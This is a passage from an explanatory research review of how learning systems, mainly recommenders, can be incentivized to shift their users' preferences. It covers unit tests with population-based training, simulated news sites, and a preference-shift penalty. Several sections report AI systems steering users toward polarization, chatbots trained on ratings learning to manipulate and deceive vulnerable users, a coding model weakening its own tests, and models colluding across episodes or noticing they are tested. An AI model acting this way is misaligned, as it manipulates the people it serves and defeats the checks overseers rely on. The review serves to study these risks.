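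The paper illustrates this with five learners that have no inner loop, always cooperate and receive 0 each. One of them switches to defecting and receives 1/2, so PBT copies it over another learner. At the next step, the original defector plays against its own earlier defection and receives −1/2, while the copy receives 1/2. One step later, both defectors receive −1/2 and the cooperators still receive 0, so under the rules of the test PBT starts copying cooperators over defectors.

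To test the two explanations separately, Krueger and colleagues replaced PBT with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximize the total reward over the interval. These learners cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step, which suggests a longer horizon can be enough to reveal the incentive. They used a different learning algorithm to test correlation without an outer loop.

### Why myopic Q-learning can fail

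Q-learning keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of how good each action is. In this experiment the algorithm ignored future rewards, so the Q-value was the average reward that had followed the action so far. The algorithm usually chose the action with the higher average, but picked one at random 10% of the time.

If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, cooperating would average −1/2 and defecting 0, so the learner would defect. But a learner that usually chooses the action with the higher average tends to repeat its last move. Most of its cooperative moves therefore follow other cooperative moves and earn 0, while most of its defections follow other defections and earn −1/2. As a result, each action's average also reflects the effect of the move before it.

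Cooperation can sustain itself. When a cooperating learner defects at random, it earns 1/2, which raises its average reward for defecting. If that average exceeds the average for cooperating, the learner begins to defect repeatedly and earns −1/2 each time, until the average for defecting falls below the average for cooperating. In the runs that failed the test, both averages stayed near −0.07.

In three of the five runs that the paper shows first, the learner cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time. In a larger set of 30 runs that includes those five, 10 learners came to cooperate most of the time and the others always defected. Krueger and colleagues extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000 and still found persistent cooperation.

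These results required a special starting point. The researchers gave each learner one invented memory, in which it had defected after a defection and earned −1/2, and set its previous move to cooperation. Without such a start, the learner always ended up defecting. The experiment therefore shows that an algorithm can ignore future rewards and still act as if they mattered, but it is not evidence that this is common.

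Engineers often divide training into episodes and assume that a system has no incentive to pursue outcomes beyond the current one. In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws on the results above to warn that what engineers call an episode may be shorter than the period over which training rewards the system. He recommends checking this by closely examining the training process and running experiments.

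He is also unsure whether policy gradients, the family of methods that includes REINFORCE, always lead to defection. Suppose a learner doesn't know whether its predecessor cooperated, and training reinforces actions more strongly when the reward is better than expected. A learner whose predecessor cooperated gets an unexpectedly high reward, and training may then reinforce cooperation, at least at first.

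Carlsmith adds that an outer loop may influence a system much less than gradient descent does. For recommenders, the outer loop most like population-based training (PBT) is a company's A/B testing. PBT produced cooperation only with many learners and frequent copying, and a company that compares a few versions over several weeks has neither.

### Tests for language models

A system that can reason might arrive at cooperation without a training quirk. The forum post *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent a reward of 1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. A "time-limited myopic" agent, which cares only about the current episode, should press it. But the agent might reason that its predecessor thinks as it does, so if it doesn't press the button, its predecessor probably didn't either, which spared it the loss of 10. Training a system myopically therefore does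 not guarantee that it will reason myopically. One commenter on the post expects policy gradients to teach reward-seeking agents to defect in such cases, but thinks they might collude if engineers selected among whole policies, as PBT does.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has published code for replicating parts of the prisoner's dilemma test. Other researchers have considered how to apply the same idea to language models. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a forum post by one of the original paper's authors, explains why this is difficult. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, seems unlikely to produce a model that acts for the sake of later consequences. But the test was designed for learning algorithms, and testers must first give a finished model the goal. If they describe the goal in a prompt, the result may depend on their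 wording, and a model that cooperates may only be imitating a far-sighted character from its training text. One participant in the discussion suggested using an invented language to give the model less to imitate.

The post's author prefers to train the model further in the test environment with myopic reinforcement learning, and would treat cooperation after that as fairly strong evidence that the system is "malign". That conclusion would be reasonable only if the learning algorithm passes the test when used on simpler systems. The Q-learner failed the test even though it consisted of only two running averages.

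In an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2025), David Lindner described a coding test with a similar structure. A language model turns a written problem into test cases and then has to solve the problem. The developer can check the answer only with the model's own test cases. If training rewards the model for its performance over both steps, the model has an incentive to write tests that are easy to pass. Lindner presented this as reward tampering because the model weakens the standard used to judge its work.

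A capable model may also realize that it is being tested. The post on consequence-blindness notes that the original paper is probably in the models' training data, and that a game this simple might reveal that it is a test. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), a study of how language models cooperate, also names this as a clear challenge for future experiments. But the study cautions against dismissing behaviour as unreal just because a model may have guessed what the testers wanted. Language models make such guesses all the time, and their behaviour still matters when it affects the real world.

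### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also tried to hide the incentive again while keeping the outer loop. Their method, context swapping, places several learners in separate copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. A learner that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma test then leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next. PBT ranks learners against each other, so helping a rival makes PBT less likely to copy the cooperator. If there are more copies of the environment than steps between PBT's selections, no learner returns to the same copy before the next selection.

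In both unit tests, context swapping reduced failures to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. With context swapping, no Q-learner cooperated more than half the time, because a learner's reward no longer depended on its own previous move. The main exception was PBT with only 10 learners and an interval of one step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

### A simulated news site

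The unit tests don't involve users, so Krueger and colleagues also built a simple simulation of news recommendation. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type has a level of loyalty, which affects how often its users visit, and a level of interest in each type of article. At every step one user arrives, the recommender chooses an article for the top position, and the user clicks on an article. Users are more likely to click on the types that interest them more, whatever the article's position.

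The recommendation then produces both forms of ADS, a changed user base and changed interests. The loyalty of that user type rises or falls in proportion to its interest in the top article, which changes the mix of future visitors. Its interest in that type of article also rises by a fixed amount, and the simulation rescales its interests so that the others become relatively weaker.

The recommender was a small neural network trained to predict which article the user would click. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 learners at a time. They ran each of 20 trials twice from the same random starting point, once with population-based training (PBT) and once without. Every ten steps, PBT ranked the learners by accuracy and replaced the worst with copies of the best, but it did not adjust the learners' settings.

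With population-based training (PBT), the recommenders became accurate sooner, the user base changed faster, and users' interests changed both faster and more in total. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up almost the whole audience.

Showing people what they already like makes them more loyal, so a more accurate recommender might cause more change even if it had not been selected for doing so. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Those trained with PBT caused less change than the others below 60% accuracy and more above it. Krueger and colleagues interpret this as suggesting that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive.

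This comparison doesn't settle whether the algorithm acts on the incentive. Recommenders trained with PBT reach high accuracy earlier, so they may spend more steps at that level while their effects on users accumulate. The published averages combine all the steps and don't rule this out. The pattern also depended on a roughly even initial mix of user types and on the user base changing faster than users' interests. Krueger and colleagues suspect that interests have to change gradually for PBT to exploit the shift, because a recommender must relearn its predictions whenever interests change.

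Context swapping had no significant effect on the speed or size of the shifts when the researchers combined it with PBT, and without PBT it mostly made learning harder. The copies of the simulation begin with identical users, but these users change differently as each copy receives different recommendations. A learner's predictions may therefore no longer fit when it moves to another copy. The method also assumes that the copies don't affect each other, which would be a problem on a real platform, where users talk to one another.

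Krueger and colleagues emphasize that ADS occurs in this simulation because they built it in. Each time a recommender puts an article at the top, the user becomes more interested in that topic, and no user ever tires of it. They call the simulation "an extremely crude representation of reality" and don't claim that hidden incentives are the main cause of fake news or filter bubbles. Their experiments show that changing the training method can lead a recommender to cause larger shifts when its users are easy to influence. If the simulated users had kept the same interests and visited equally often regardless of what they saw, there would have been no shift for PBT to exploit.

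## Simulated users: planned steering and unplanned drift

A long-horizon recommender can gain from users who are easy to influence even without an outer loop, because its training credits later clicks to earlier recommendations. Researchers can test whether a system learns to exploit this by running it on simulated users, whose preferences they set at the start and can read at every step. They must then separate planned steering from unplanned drift. Steering is planned if the policy includes recommendations that training produced only because they change the user. If preferences move but the system would have shown the same items even without that effect, the drift is unplanned.

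### A recommender that polarizes its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a simulation in which a recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing news source. The user has a separate probability of clicking on an item from each source. These probabilities are hidden from the recommender, which has access only to the number of items shown and clicked from each source. Each click earns the recommender one point, discounted so that a click on the last item is worth about 97% of a click on the first.

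The simulated population has five users.

| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Kasirzadeh and Evans then added a rule for how users change, loosely based on field research into exposure to opposing views. Whenever a left-wing user gets a right-wing item, the user's probability of clicking on left-wing items is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1. Right-wing users respond to left-wing items in the same way, and nothing else in the simulation changes users. The probability can't rise above 0.75, because the researchers thought it unrealistic for anyone to click on everything from their own side.

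Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with Q-learning, this time counting future rewards, and drew one of the five users at random for each training episode. Recommender research more often uses deep Q-learning, which stores its estimates in a neural network. They chose the simpler version because, with enough training, it provably converges on the best policy. A deep version might have settled on a harmless policy even if steering earned more reward, and the experiment would then have shown little.

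After training, the recommender ran through 10,000 evaluation episodes with each user. With the two left-wing users, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing items during roughly the first quarter of an episode, and the clicks revealed what kind of user it had. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing items, although these users click on only one in ten of them. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing items, which the user was now more likely to click. With right-wing users it did the reverse.

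The evidence for tampering is the middle phase, when the recommender shows right-wing items to a user already identified as left-wing from their clicks. If recommendations didn't change users' preferences, this would only lose clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans infer tampering from this pattern, but they don't report the comparison in their own definition, which would require training a second recommender without the polarization rule. The inference is still good if training came close to the best policy.

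The centrist user was an exception. The recommender showed this user mostly centrist items, which Kasirzadeh and Evans interpret as a sign that it had recognized it could not influence the user. The polarization rule offers a simpler explanation. It applies only to left-wing and right-wing users, so no recommendation could raise the centrist's click probabilities, and training never rewarded attempts to do so. Nobody tells the recommender which type a user belongs to, so it had to distinguish centrists from the others by their clicks, which shows that it had not just learned one fixed sequence for everybody.

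Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested the trained recommender on four users who were not in its training, two with more extreme preferences and two partisans who rarely click on centrist items. The same three phases appeared. This generalization is modest, because a new user who clicks mainly on left-wing items produces much the same counts as the left-wing users in training, and the same rule polarizes both.

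### Why a crude baseline earned about as much

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the trained recommender with a simple policy they wrote by hand. This policy recommends at random for the first third of the episode and then always picks the source with the best click rate so far. It earned rewards similar to the trained recommender's.

They think the small gain makes their finding more worrying, since training settled on the tampering policy every time even though others were nearly as good. But the small gain is also evidence against steering being very profitable. If steering adds so little, a company could give it up at almost no cost, and a less thorough learning algorithm might never find it.

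The baseline may also owe part of its reward to polarization. In ten random recommendations, a left-wing user gets on average 3.3 right-wing items, and each makes the user more partisan. Kasirzadeh and Evans mention that such a policy may polarize by chance, but they don't calculate how much it gains from doing so. To illustrate the size of the gain for the strong left user, suppose that the polarization factor is always 1.1 (the paper requires only that it average more than 1) and that the baseline correctly identifies the user's favourite source after ten rounds.

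| Policy for the strong left user | Expected clicks with polarization | Expected clicks if items had no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 centrist and 4 left-wing items, then 7 right-wing, then 15 left-wing | 13.95 | 8.7 |
| 10 random items, then 20 left-wing | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| 4 centrist and 4 left-wing items, then 22 left-wing | 10.8 | 10.8 |

In this example, the baseline gets 3.3 of its 13.3 clicks from polarizing the user by accident. It does not exploit user tampering, because it would follow the same procedure even if recommendations changed nobody. But it raises the user's probability of clicking on left-wing items from 0.40 to about 0.56 on average, compared with 0.75 for the steering policy. Only the policy in the last row leaves the user unchanged, and it gets clearly less reward. Matching the tampering policy's reward is therefore not evidence that a policy leaves its users unchanged.

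### Rewards designed to polarize

The recommender in that simulation was trained with an ordinary reward for clicks. The simulation inspired a master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022), which looked at what a recommender would learn if someone chose its rewards to change people's politics. Sparr presents this as a future risk and doesn't claim that any platform does it.

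Sparr's simulated users have a political belief between −1 (far left) and 1 (far right), and the recommender chooses among seven categories of content on the same scale. Content close to a user's belief pulls the user towards it, and content far away pushes the user in the opposite direction. New users hardly change, but each click makes them easier to influence, which Sparr interprets as growing trust in the platform. Users who keep getting items they don't click on become dissatisfied and may leave for good.

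Sparr trained three recommenders with a form of deep Q-learning. The first got a point for every click, the second only for clicks on far-left or far-right content, and the third only for clicks on the three categories around the centre. He compared them with random recommendations and with a hand-written baseline that samples for 25 rounds and then shows the most-clicked category. The figures below come from a fixed population of 1,000 test users.

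| Recommender | Share of items clicked | Share of users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 17% | 100% |
| Hand-written baseline | 61% | 20% |
| Rewarded for all clicks | 60% | 15% |
| Rewarded for clicks on extreme content | 59% | 18% |
| Rewarded for clicks on moderate content | 51% | 23% |

Most users of the polarizing recommender ended up near one end of the scale or the other, as its reward favoured. It showed people with mild views mild content until they trusted the platform, then switched to extreme content. It had the most trouble with users in the centre, nearly half of whom left. The depolarizing recommender also succeeded, but with more difficulty. Sparr suggests this was because it could only pull users' views toward nearby content, while the polarizing one could also push them away from distant content.

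Neither recommender got more clicks than the one with the ordinary reward, and both lost more users. Sparr calls this a strong argument against deploying such systems, though he thinks better training might reduce the drop in performance.

In Sparr's simulation, the recommender with the ordinary reward did not drive its users to the extremes, even though opposing content polarizes people there too. The chance of a click in Sparr's model depends on the distance between the item and the user's belief, so a far-left user is no more likely to click far-left items than a centrist is to click centrist ones. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's model, a polarized user clicks more. A recommender rewarded for clicks therefore gains by polarizing people only if polarized people click more, and neither simulation can show whether real people do.

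Sparr's ordinary recommender still moved its users, who gathered around two points, at about −0.5 and 0.25, with nobody on the far right by the end. He writes that this recommender had no incentive to shift preferences. That seems too strong, since a user who has moved closer to an item is more likely to click on similar ones. But the hand-written baseline, which only picks the category with the best click rate, also pushed its users into narrow bands of belief, so such clustering does not require planning.

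In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) also used simulated users, this time to test chatbots. They trained language models by reinforcement learning on simulated user ratings, such as a thumbs up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else, which makes the problem hard to notice. This resembles the profiling phase of the news recommender, but a chatbot can get its thumbs up within one conversation, without changing what the person wants afterwards. The result shows that models can learn to find people who are open to manipulation, but it doesn't show how common such people are, because the researchers simulated the vulnerable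 users.

### When preferences move and the policy doesn't depend on it

In another example with invented numbers, a user clicks on topic A with probability 0.40 and on topic B with probability 0.38. Each time the system shows a topic, the probability of a click on it rises by 0.01. A myopic system shows A because 0.40 is higher. This raises the probability for A to 0.41, so the system shows A again. After twenty showings, the probability for A is 0.60, while the probability for B is still 0.38.

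The user's slight preference has become a strong one. The platform has also gained, with 9.9 expected clicks over the twenty rounds compared with 8.0 if A had stayed at 0.40. But if showing an item had no effect on preferences, the same training would still have produced a system that shows A twenty times. The two systems could differ only after showing B several times in a row, which neither ever does. Judged by what the user is shown, the myopic system therefore does not meet Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for exploiting user tampering.

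A long-horizon system also shows A, because showing B twenty times would bring only 9.5 expected clicks. That system has an incentive to change the user, but nobody could tell from its recommendations whether it acts on that incentive.

If each showing of B added 0.02 instead of 0.01, twenty showings of B would bring 11.4 expected clicks, against 9.9 for A. B would then be like topic C in the earlier example. Only a long-horizon system would show B, so finding B in the feed would be evidence that the system was pursuing the incentive.

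Even large drift is therefore not evidence by itself that a system pursues an incentive to change its users. Drift can occur just because users' preferences are changeable and the system keeps showing them content.

### Interests that grow without limit

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) studies this kind of drift mathematically. It represents a user's interest in an item by a number μ, which is positive if the user likes the item and negative if the user dislikes it. Interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they started. The degeneracy is weak if the distance passes any given limit at some time but may shrink again, and strong if it eventually passes any given limit and stays above it.

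In the simulation, a user whose interest in an item is μ clicks on it with probability σ(μ) = 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). A click raises the interest by a small step δ, and ignoring the item lowers it by δ, so the expected change after one showing is δ × (2σ(μ) − 1). For an item with μ = 1, the click probability is 0.73, and the interest rises by 0.46δ on average. For an item with μ = −1, it falls by the same amount. If δ is positive, users therefore tend to like liked items more and disliked items less, and the expected change is larger the further the interest is from zero.

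The theorems behind this do not depend on that formula. A user's interest in an item that the system keeps showing degenerates weakly if the interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain level and of falling when it is below that level. It degenerates strongly if, in addition, each change in interest is limited in size, and very high interests rise and very low ones fall by at least some fixed amount on average. Jiang and colleagues call these conditions mild, but the conditions for strong degeneration include the assumption that strong interests keep strengthening, which a sceptic would question.

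They compared five recommenders, each of which showed the user five items at every step:

| Recommender | How it chooses items |
|---|---|
| Random | By chance |
| Oracle | Highest current interest, which it knows exactly |
| Optimal Oracle | Largest step δ, which it knows exactly |
| Upper confidence bound | Best click record, with a bonus for items it has rarely shown |
| Thompson sampling | Chance draws from its estimates of each item's appeal |

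The Optimal Oracle made interests degenerate fastest, followed by the Oracle, Thompson sampling, the upper confidence bound method and random recommendations. The user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to the five items with the strongest reinforcement, except under random recommendations.

The Oracle is myopic and chooses items by how much the user likes them now, so any drift it causes is unplanned. The Optimal Oracle steers the user by choosing items for how much the user will come to like them. Over time, the fastest-growing interests become the strongest, and from then on both systems pick the same items. Someone who began watching at that stage could not tell which was running. The researchers gave the Optimal Oracle δ, so its success does not show that a learning algorithm would find the same policy.

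Even random recommendations made interests degenerate, though more slowly. In this model, part of the change in a user's interests comes from how the user responds to seeing items at all, and the recommender affects how fast it happens. Adding some randomness to a recommender's choices is a common remedy for narrow feeds, but it can speed up the degeneration by helping the system discover the items with the strongest reinforcement. Jiang and colleagues recommend adding new items at a steady rate, so that no item has to appear more than a limited number of times.

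Other models lead to a similar result. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022), by Dean and Morgenstern, studies biased assimilation, the tendency to interpret content in a way that fits the views one already holds. It cites earlier work by Hazla and colleagues on a population in which everyone sees the same content at each step. Even if that content is chosen at random, the population almost surely becomes polarized in the long run. That setting has no personalization and no reward to maximize. If a real population behaved like this, we could not infer from its polarization what its recommender was trained to do.

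### Behaviour that changes while preferences stay fixed

Clicks can also drift without any change in preferences. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated users whose tastes never change. They use the term algorithmic confounding for cases where engineers train a system on behaviour that earlier recommendations influenced, so that the data reflect both what users like and what the system showed them.

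Each of their simulated users gets a certain value from each item and knows most of that value in advance, 98% on average. An item's place in the list strongly affects whether the user picks it, without changing the user's taste. The user multiplies each item's known value by n^(−0.8), where n is its place in the list, and picks the item with the highest result. An item in tenth place therefore has to be worth more than six times as much to the user as the item in first place to be chosen over it.

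Chaney and colleagues ran the simulation with communities of 100 users and several standard types of recommender, which they trained either once or again after every round. Users' choices became more alike than they would have been under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true tastes, and repeated training made the effect stronger. This did not give users more value, and those who got the least tended to be those whose behaviour had become most like other people's. An observer who saw only the clicks might easily conclude, wrongly, that the recommender had given everyone the same tastes.

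The size and even the presence of this effect depend on how researchers measure it. Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the one whose preferences were most similar, according to the recommender's own estimates, and counted the items both had chosen. Those estimates change every time the recommender is retrained. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) kept the simulated environment largely the same but formed the pairs from users' true preferences, which stay constant. Under Chaney and colleagues' measure, every recommender made behaviour more uniform than the ideal one did, but that result did not hold when the pairs were based on true preferences. The paper considers both definitions reasonable, which makes the original conclusion much less secure.

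Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2020) argue in *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* that modelling people realistically is at least as hard as building a good recommender, so they used deliberately simple test users. One has no preferences and always takes the top recommendation, so any trend in what it consumes must come from the recommender. Another has an adjustable liking for some attribute of the items, such as popularity, which shows how strongly the system responds to a taste the user already has.

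Yao and colleagues applied the method to a film recommender and to a large production system, and found that the amount of popular content a user gets changes during a simulation and depends heavily on the user's tastes. They also recommend testing unusual users, such as the few people whom a food recommender might encourage to skip meals for dessert. An average over all users would hide them, much as it would hide the 2% whom the chatbots targeted. But a test user with fixed tastes can only show what the system offers, so this kind of test can't measure how years of such offers would affect a person.

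### Simulations from 2025 and 2026

Newer simulations start from records of real behaviour. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) uses the purchase histories of Amazon customers. For each purchase, a simulated customer follows the recommender with a certain probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chooses alone. The researchers regularly retrained the recommenders on the simulated purchases. They found that recommendations made individual customers' purchases more varied but concentrated total demand on fewer items.

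A few months later, the same group revised the first half of this conclusion. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) added listening records from the music service Last.fm and simulated eight types of recommender over two years. It measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when someone consumes all their items equally often and approaches 1 when a few items account for nearly everything. At the end of the simulated period, customers who relied more on recommendations often had more varied purchases than those who relied on them less, and music listeners who relied more on recommendations always had more varied listening. But within each simulation, individual variety fell from month to month, whatever the adoption rate. The researchers conclude that the apparent increase in variety came from comparing end states without considering how each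 had developed.

They blame the feedback loop for the decline. Their own results suggest that this is at most part of the explanation, because consumption narrowed even at an adoption rate of zero, where simulated users never choose from the recommender's list. A more likely cause is the rule users follow when they choose without the recommender. It draws 40% of the candidate items from those the user has consumed most and another 40% from those that are most popular overall, so past choices tend to be repeated. As with the random recommender in Jiang and colleagues' simulation, the way the researchers modelled the user already produces a decline.

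The effects on total demand are better evidence of what recommenders do, since they vary with the adoption rate. On the Amazon data, one recommender raised the Gini coefficient for all purchases from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. On Last.fm the differences were much smaller. None of these figures measures preferences, because a customer who buys more of the most popular coffee may have come to like it or may just have found it at the top of the list.

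In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) gave simulated users the ability to notice that their opinions are changing and respond, which most models leave out. Each user has an innate opinion between −1 and 1. After a click, the user's new opinion is a weighted average of the innate opinion, the opinions of their social contacts and the recommended item. Without a click, the average excludes the item. A reactive user clicks less and less often while their opinion is too far from the innate one.

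One version of the model replaces social contacts with the user's own previous opinion. Suppose that after a click the innate opinion has a weight of 0.5, the previous opinion 0.3 and the item 0.2. A user who starts at 0 and always clicks on content at position 1 drifts to about 0.29 and stops, because the innate opinion keeps pulling them back. If the user then stops clicking, the opinion falls to 0.11 after one step and 0.04 after two.

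Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that a reactive user's probability of clicking almost surely goes to zero if the recommendations and the contacts' opinions are far enough from the user's innate opinion. The recommender can then influence the user only indirectly, through contacts who keep clicking. Because the platform loses the user's clicks, a system that steered such users too far would earn less reward. But this protection depends on the pull towards an innate opinion. Jiang and colleagues' model has no such pull, and a user who stopped clicking would come to dislike the items on offer rather than return to their earlier interests.

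### What each result assumes about users

In every one of these simulations, the researchers decided how users respond before they ran anything. The table lists the decisions that matter most.

| Simulation | Assumption about users | Result that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Evans | Opposing content makes partisans click more on their own side, and nobody ever leaves | The recommender shows partisans opposing content |
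| Sparr | Clicks depend on the distance between item and belief, and dissatisfied users leave | Polarizing users brings no extra clicks |
| Williams and Carroll | A small share of users reward manipulation with good ratings | Chatbots learn to target those users |
| Jiang and colleagues | Clicking strengthens an interest, ignoring an item weakens it, and nothing pulls interests back | Interests grow without limit, even with random recommendations |
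| *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, on earlier work | People take in content in a way that fits their existing views | Random content polarizes a population |
| Chaney and colleagues | Tastes are fixed, and position in the list strongly affects choice | Behaviour becomes more alike without any change in taste |
| Barlacchi and colleagues | People choosing alone favour popular items and their own past choices | Consumption narrows even without recommendations |
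| Mollabagher and Naghizadeh | Opinions return towards an innate position, and users notice when they drift | Users can limit the drift by clicking less |

Several of these assumptions contradict each other. A person's interest in a subject can't both grow without limit and return to an innate position. More simulations of the same kind won't settle which assumption is right, because their results follow from whatever rule the designers put in.

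*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) distinguishes two ways of obtaining such a rule. Researchers can take it from existing models, often models of opinion dynamics, which were developed to describe how people influence each other rather than how a feed influences them. Or they can learn it from data on how users' behaviour changed after different recommendations. This is harder because the records contain only clicks and each user has seen only one sequence of recommendations.

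## Estimating a recommender's effect on preferences and penalizing it

Platforms log what they show each user and what the user chooses. Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022 using these records to check a recommender before it goes live. Engineers would predict how the new policy would shift users' preferences, score the predicted shifts, and train the recommender to avoid the suspicious ones. They tested the idea on simulated users because they could compare the predictions with true preferences only in simulation.

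### Estimating preferences from choices

At each step, the recommender shows a list of items, called a slate, and the user picks one. The user's preferences are again the hidden list of numbers u. Other hidden characteristics of the user, such as what they expect the feed to show next, affect how u changes, but the method doesn't model them directly.

It does assume that researchers know how preferences lead to choices. The chance of picking an item is proportional to exp(β × value), as in the earlier rule, times the item's share of the slate. Suppose a user values football at 1 and cooking at 0, and β is 1. If half the slate is football and the rest is cooking, the user picks football 73% of the time. If only a fifth is football, this falls to 40%. The choice model attributes the fall to the change in the slate, so the estimate of the user's taste stays the same.

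Carroll and colleagues argue that an assumption of this kind is nearly unavoidable. A standard algorithm can learn the choice rule and the hidden preferences together, but it requires preferences to change linearly and researchers to know how many hidden variables there are. The team expected neither condition to hold for real people. They also point out that earlier work on preference shifts assumed more, because it specified the whole rule by which users change.

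The method learns that rule with a neural network, which takes in a user's past slates and choices and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The data doesn't include the preferences themselves, so the researchers train the network on users' choices instead. They put the predicted preferences and the next slate into the choice model, which gives each item a probability, and they adjust the network to make the item the user picked more probable.

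### Simulating a policy that nobody has deployed

The trained network can stand in for users in a simulation. The network estimates a user's next preferences from the user's record. The new policy produces a slate, and the choice model draws a choice from it. The simulation adds the slate and the choice to the record and repeats these steps as many times as needed. Averaging many runs gives a forecast of the user's preferences under the new policy.

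This forecast begins with users as they are now. If earlier recommenders have already driven users to an extreme, a new policy that keeps them there will look harmless. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a second network to infer a user's preferences at the start of the record from later choices. A third network uses those initial preferences to predict what the user's preferences would have become under a different policy.

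All these forecasts need varied records, because a new policy will show people sequences of slates that no earlier policy produced, and the network has to predict how they would respond. Carroll and colleagues hope that real platforms have used enough different policies to make such predictions reasonable.

### Distance from a safe shift

A forecast alone does not indicate whether a shift is bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid defining bad shifts and instead name a few "safe shifts", which they trust enough to use as baselines. They then measure how far a policy's effect departs from them. The distance is

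D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ^π − xₜ · uₜ^safe],

where xₜ is the item the user picks at step t under policy π, uₜ^π is the user's preferences at that step, and uₜ^safe is what those preferences would have been under the safe shift. In words, researchers take the items the user picked, ask how much the user values them now, and subtract how much the same user would have valued them under the baseline.

In the experiments, preferences and items are directions on a circle, and an item's value is the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose a recommender has moved a user's preferences from 130° to 270°, and the user picks an item at 270°. The item's value is now 1, but under the original preferences it would have been cos 140°, or −0.77. This step adds the difference, 1.77, to the distance.

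D can be zero even when preferences have changed, although the paper calls it a distance. For example, a user who has shifted from 130° to 80° and picks an item at 105° values it as much as they would have before. D is negative if the baseline user would have liked the item more. It measures whether the chosen items would have suited the baseline user, and only indirectly how much the user's preferences have changed.

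The paper uses two baselines. The first is the user's initial preferences, so every lasting change counts as a potential problem. The authors call this baseline "very crude" and do not want a system that tries to keep people's tastes fixed.

The second is the natural preference shift, how the user would have changed without the recommender. Ideally, this would be the shift in someone who could see and process all the available content and fully control how their preferences developed. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so the researchers substitute a user who gets random recommendations, which at least removes the policy's influence over what the user sees.

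### How the penalty works in training

To train a recommender against unwanted shifts, Carroll and colleagues subtract both distances from its reward, with weights ν₁ and ν₂. Each distance contains the user's current engagement, so the terms can be collected:

engagement − ν₁D(initial) − ν₂D(natural) = (1 − ν₁ − ν₂) × engagement + ν₁ × value under initial preferences + ν₂ × value under natural preferences.

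In the experiments, the three terms on the right have equal weight. This amounts to setting ν₁ and ν₂ to 1/3 and multiplying everything by three, which does not change which policy is best. The penalty therefore becomes a bonus for items the user would have valued without the recommender's influence.

The A-and-C example shows how this changes the best policy. The table below uses click probabilities instead of values, and the random recommender shows A or C with equal probability. The random recommender's user also comes to like A, and the probability of a click rises from 0.4 in round one to about 0.69 on average by round ten.

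| Showings of C before switching to A | Expected clicks | Expected clicks under initial preferences | Expected clicks under natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 13.8 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 13.8 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 13.6 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 4.8 | 13.1 |

A system rewarded only for clicks shows C three times. With the penalty, showing C once is as good as never showing it, and each further showing lowers the sum. If the two baselines had any less weight, showing C once would raise the sum. A system will still steer users' preferences when the extra engagement adds more to the sum than the penalty subtracts.

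The two baselines also give different distances for the same policy. After three showings of C, the user's preferences are 2.1 from their initial preferences but only 0.4 from their natural preferences, because random recommendations would have made the user nearly as fond of A.

### The simulated users

Carroll and colleagues based their simulated users on an economic theory by Bernheim and colleagues, in which people partly choose their own preferences. The users tend to move towards preferences that they expect future recommendations to satisfy, and they expect those recommendations to resemble whatever is most common in the current ones. A recommender can therefore change users' preferences by showing mostly one kind of content, which they come to expect and then to like.

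The users' initial preferences cluster around 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°. Content is spread evenly around the circle. β sets how consistently users pick what they like, and it varies with their position on the circle, with peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. Users near either peak choose more predictably and so produce more engagement, especially at 270°.

The researchers generated 10,000 records of ten steps each, using 7,500 to train the networks and the rest to check them. Half the records came from a policy that picked at random among slates concentrated on one kind of content. The other half came from a policy that showed an even mix of all content 80% of the time. They chose the second policy so that the records would include recommendations close to those of the random recommender that defines natural shifts. A commercial platform may have few such records, since random recommendations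 usually get fewer clicks.

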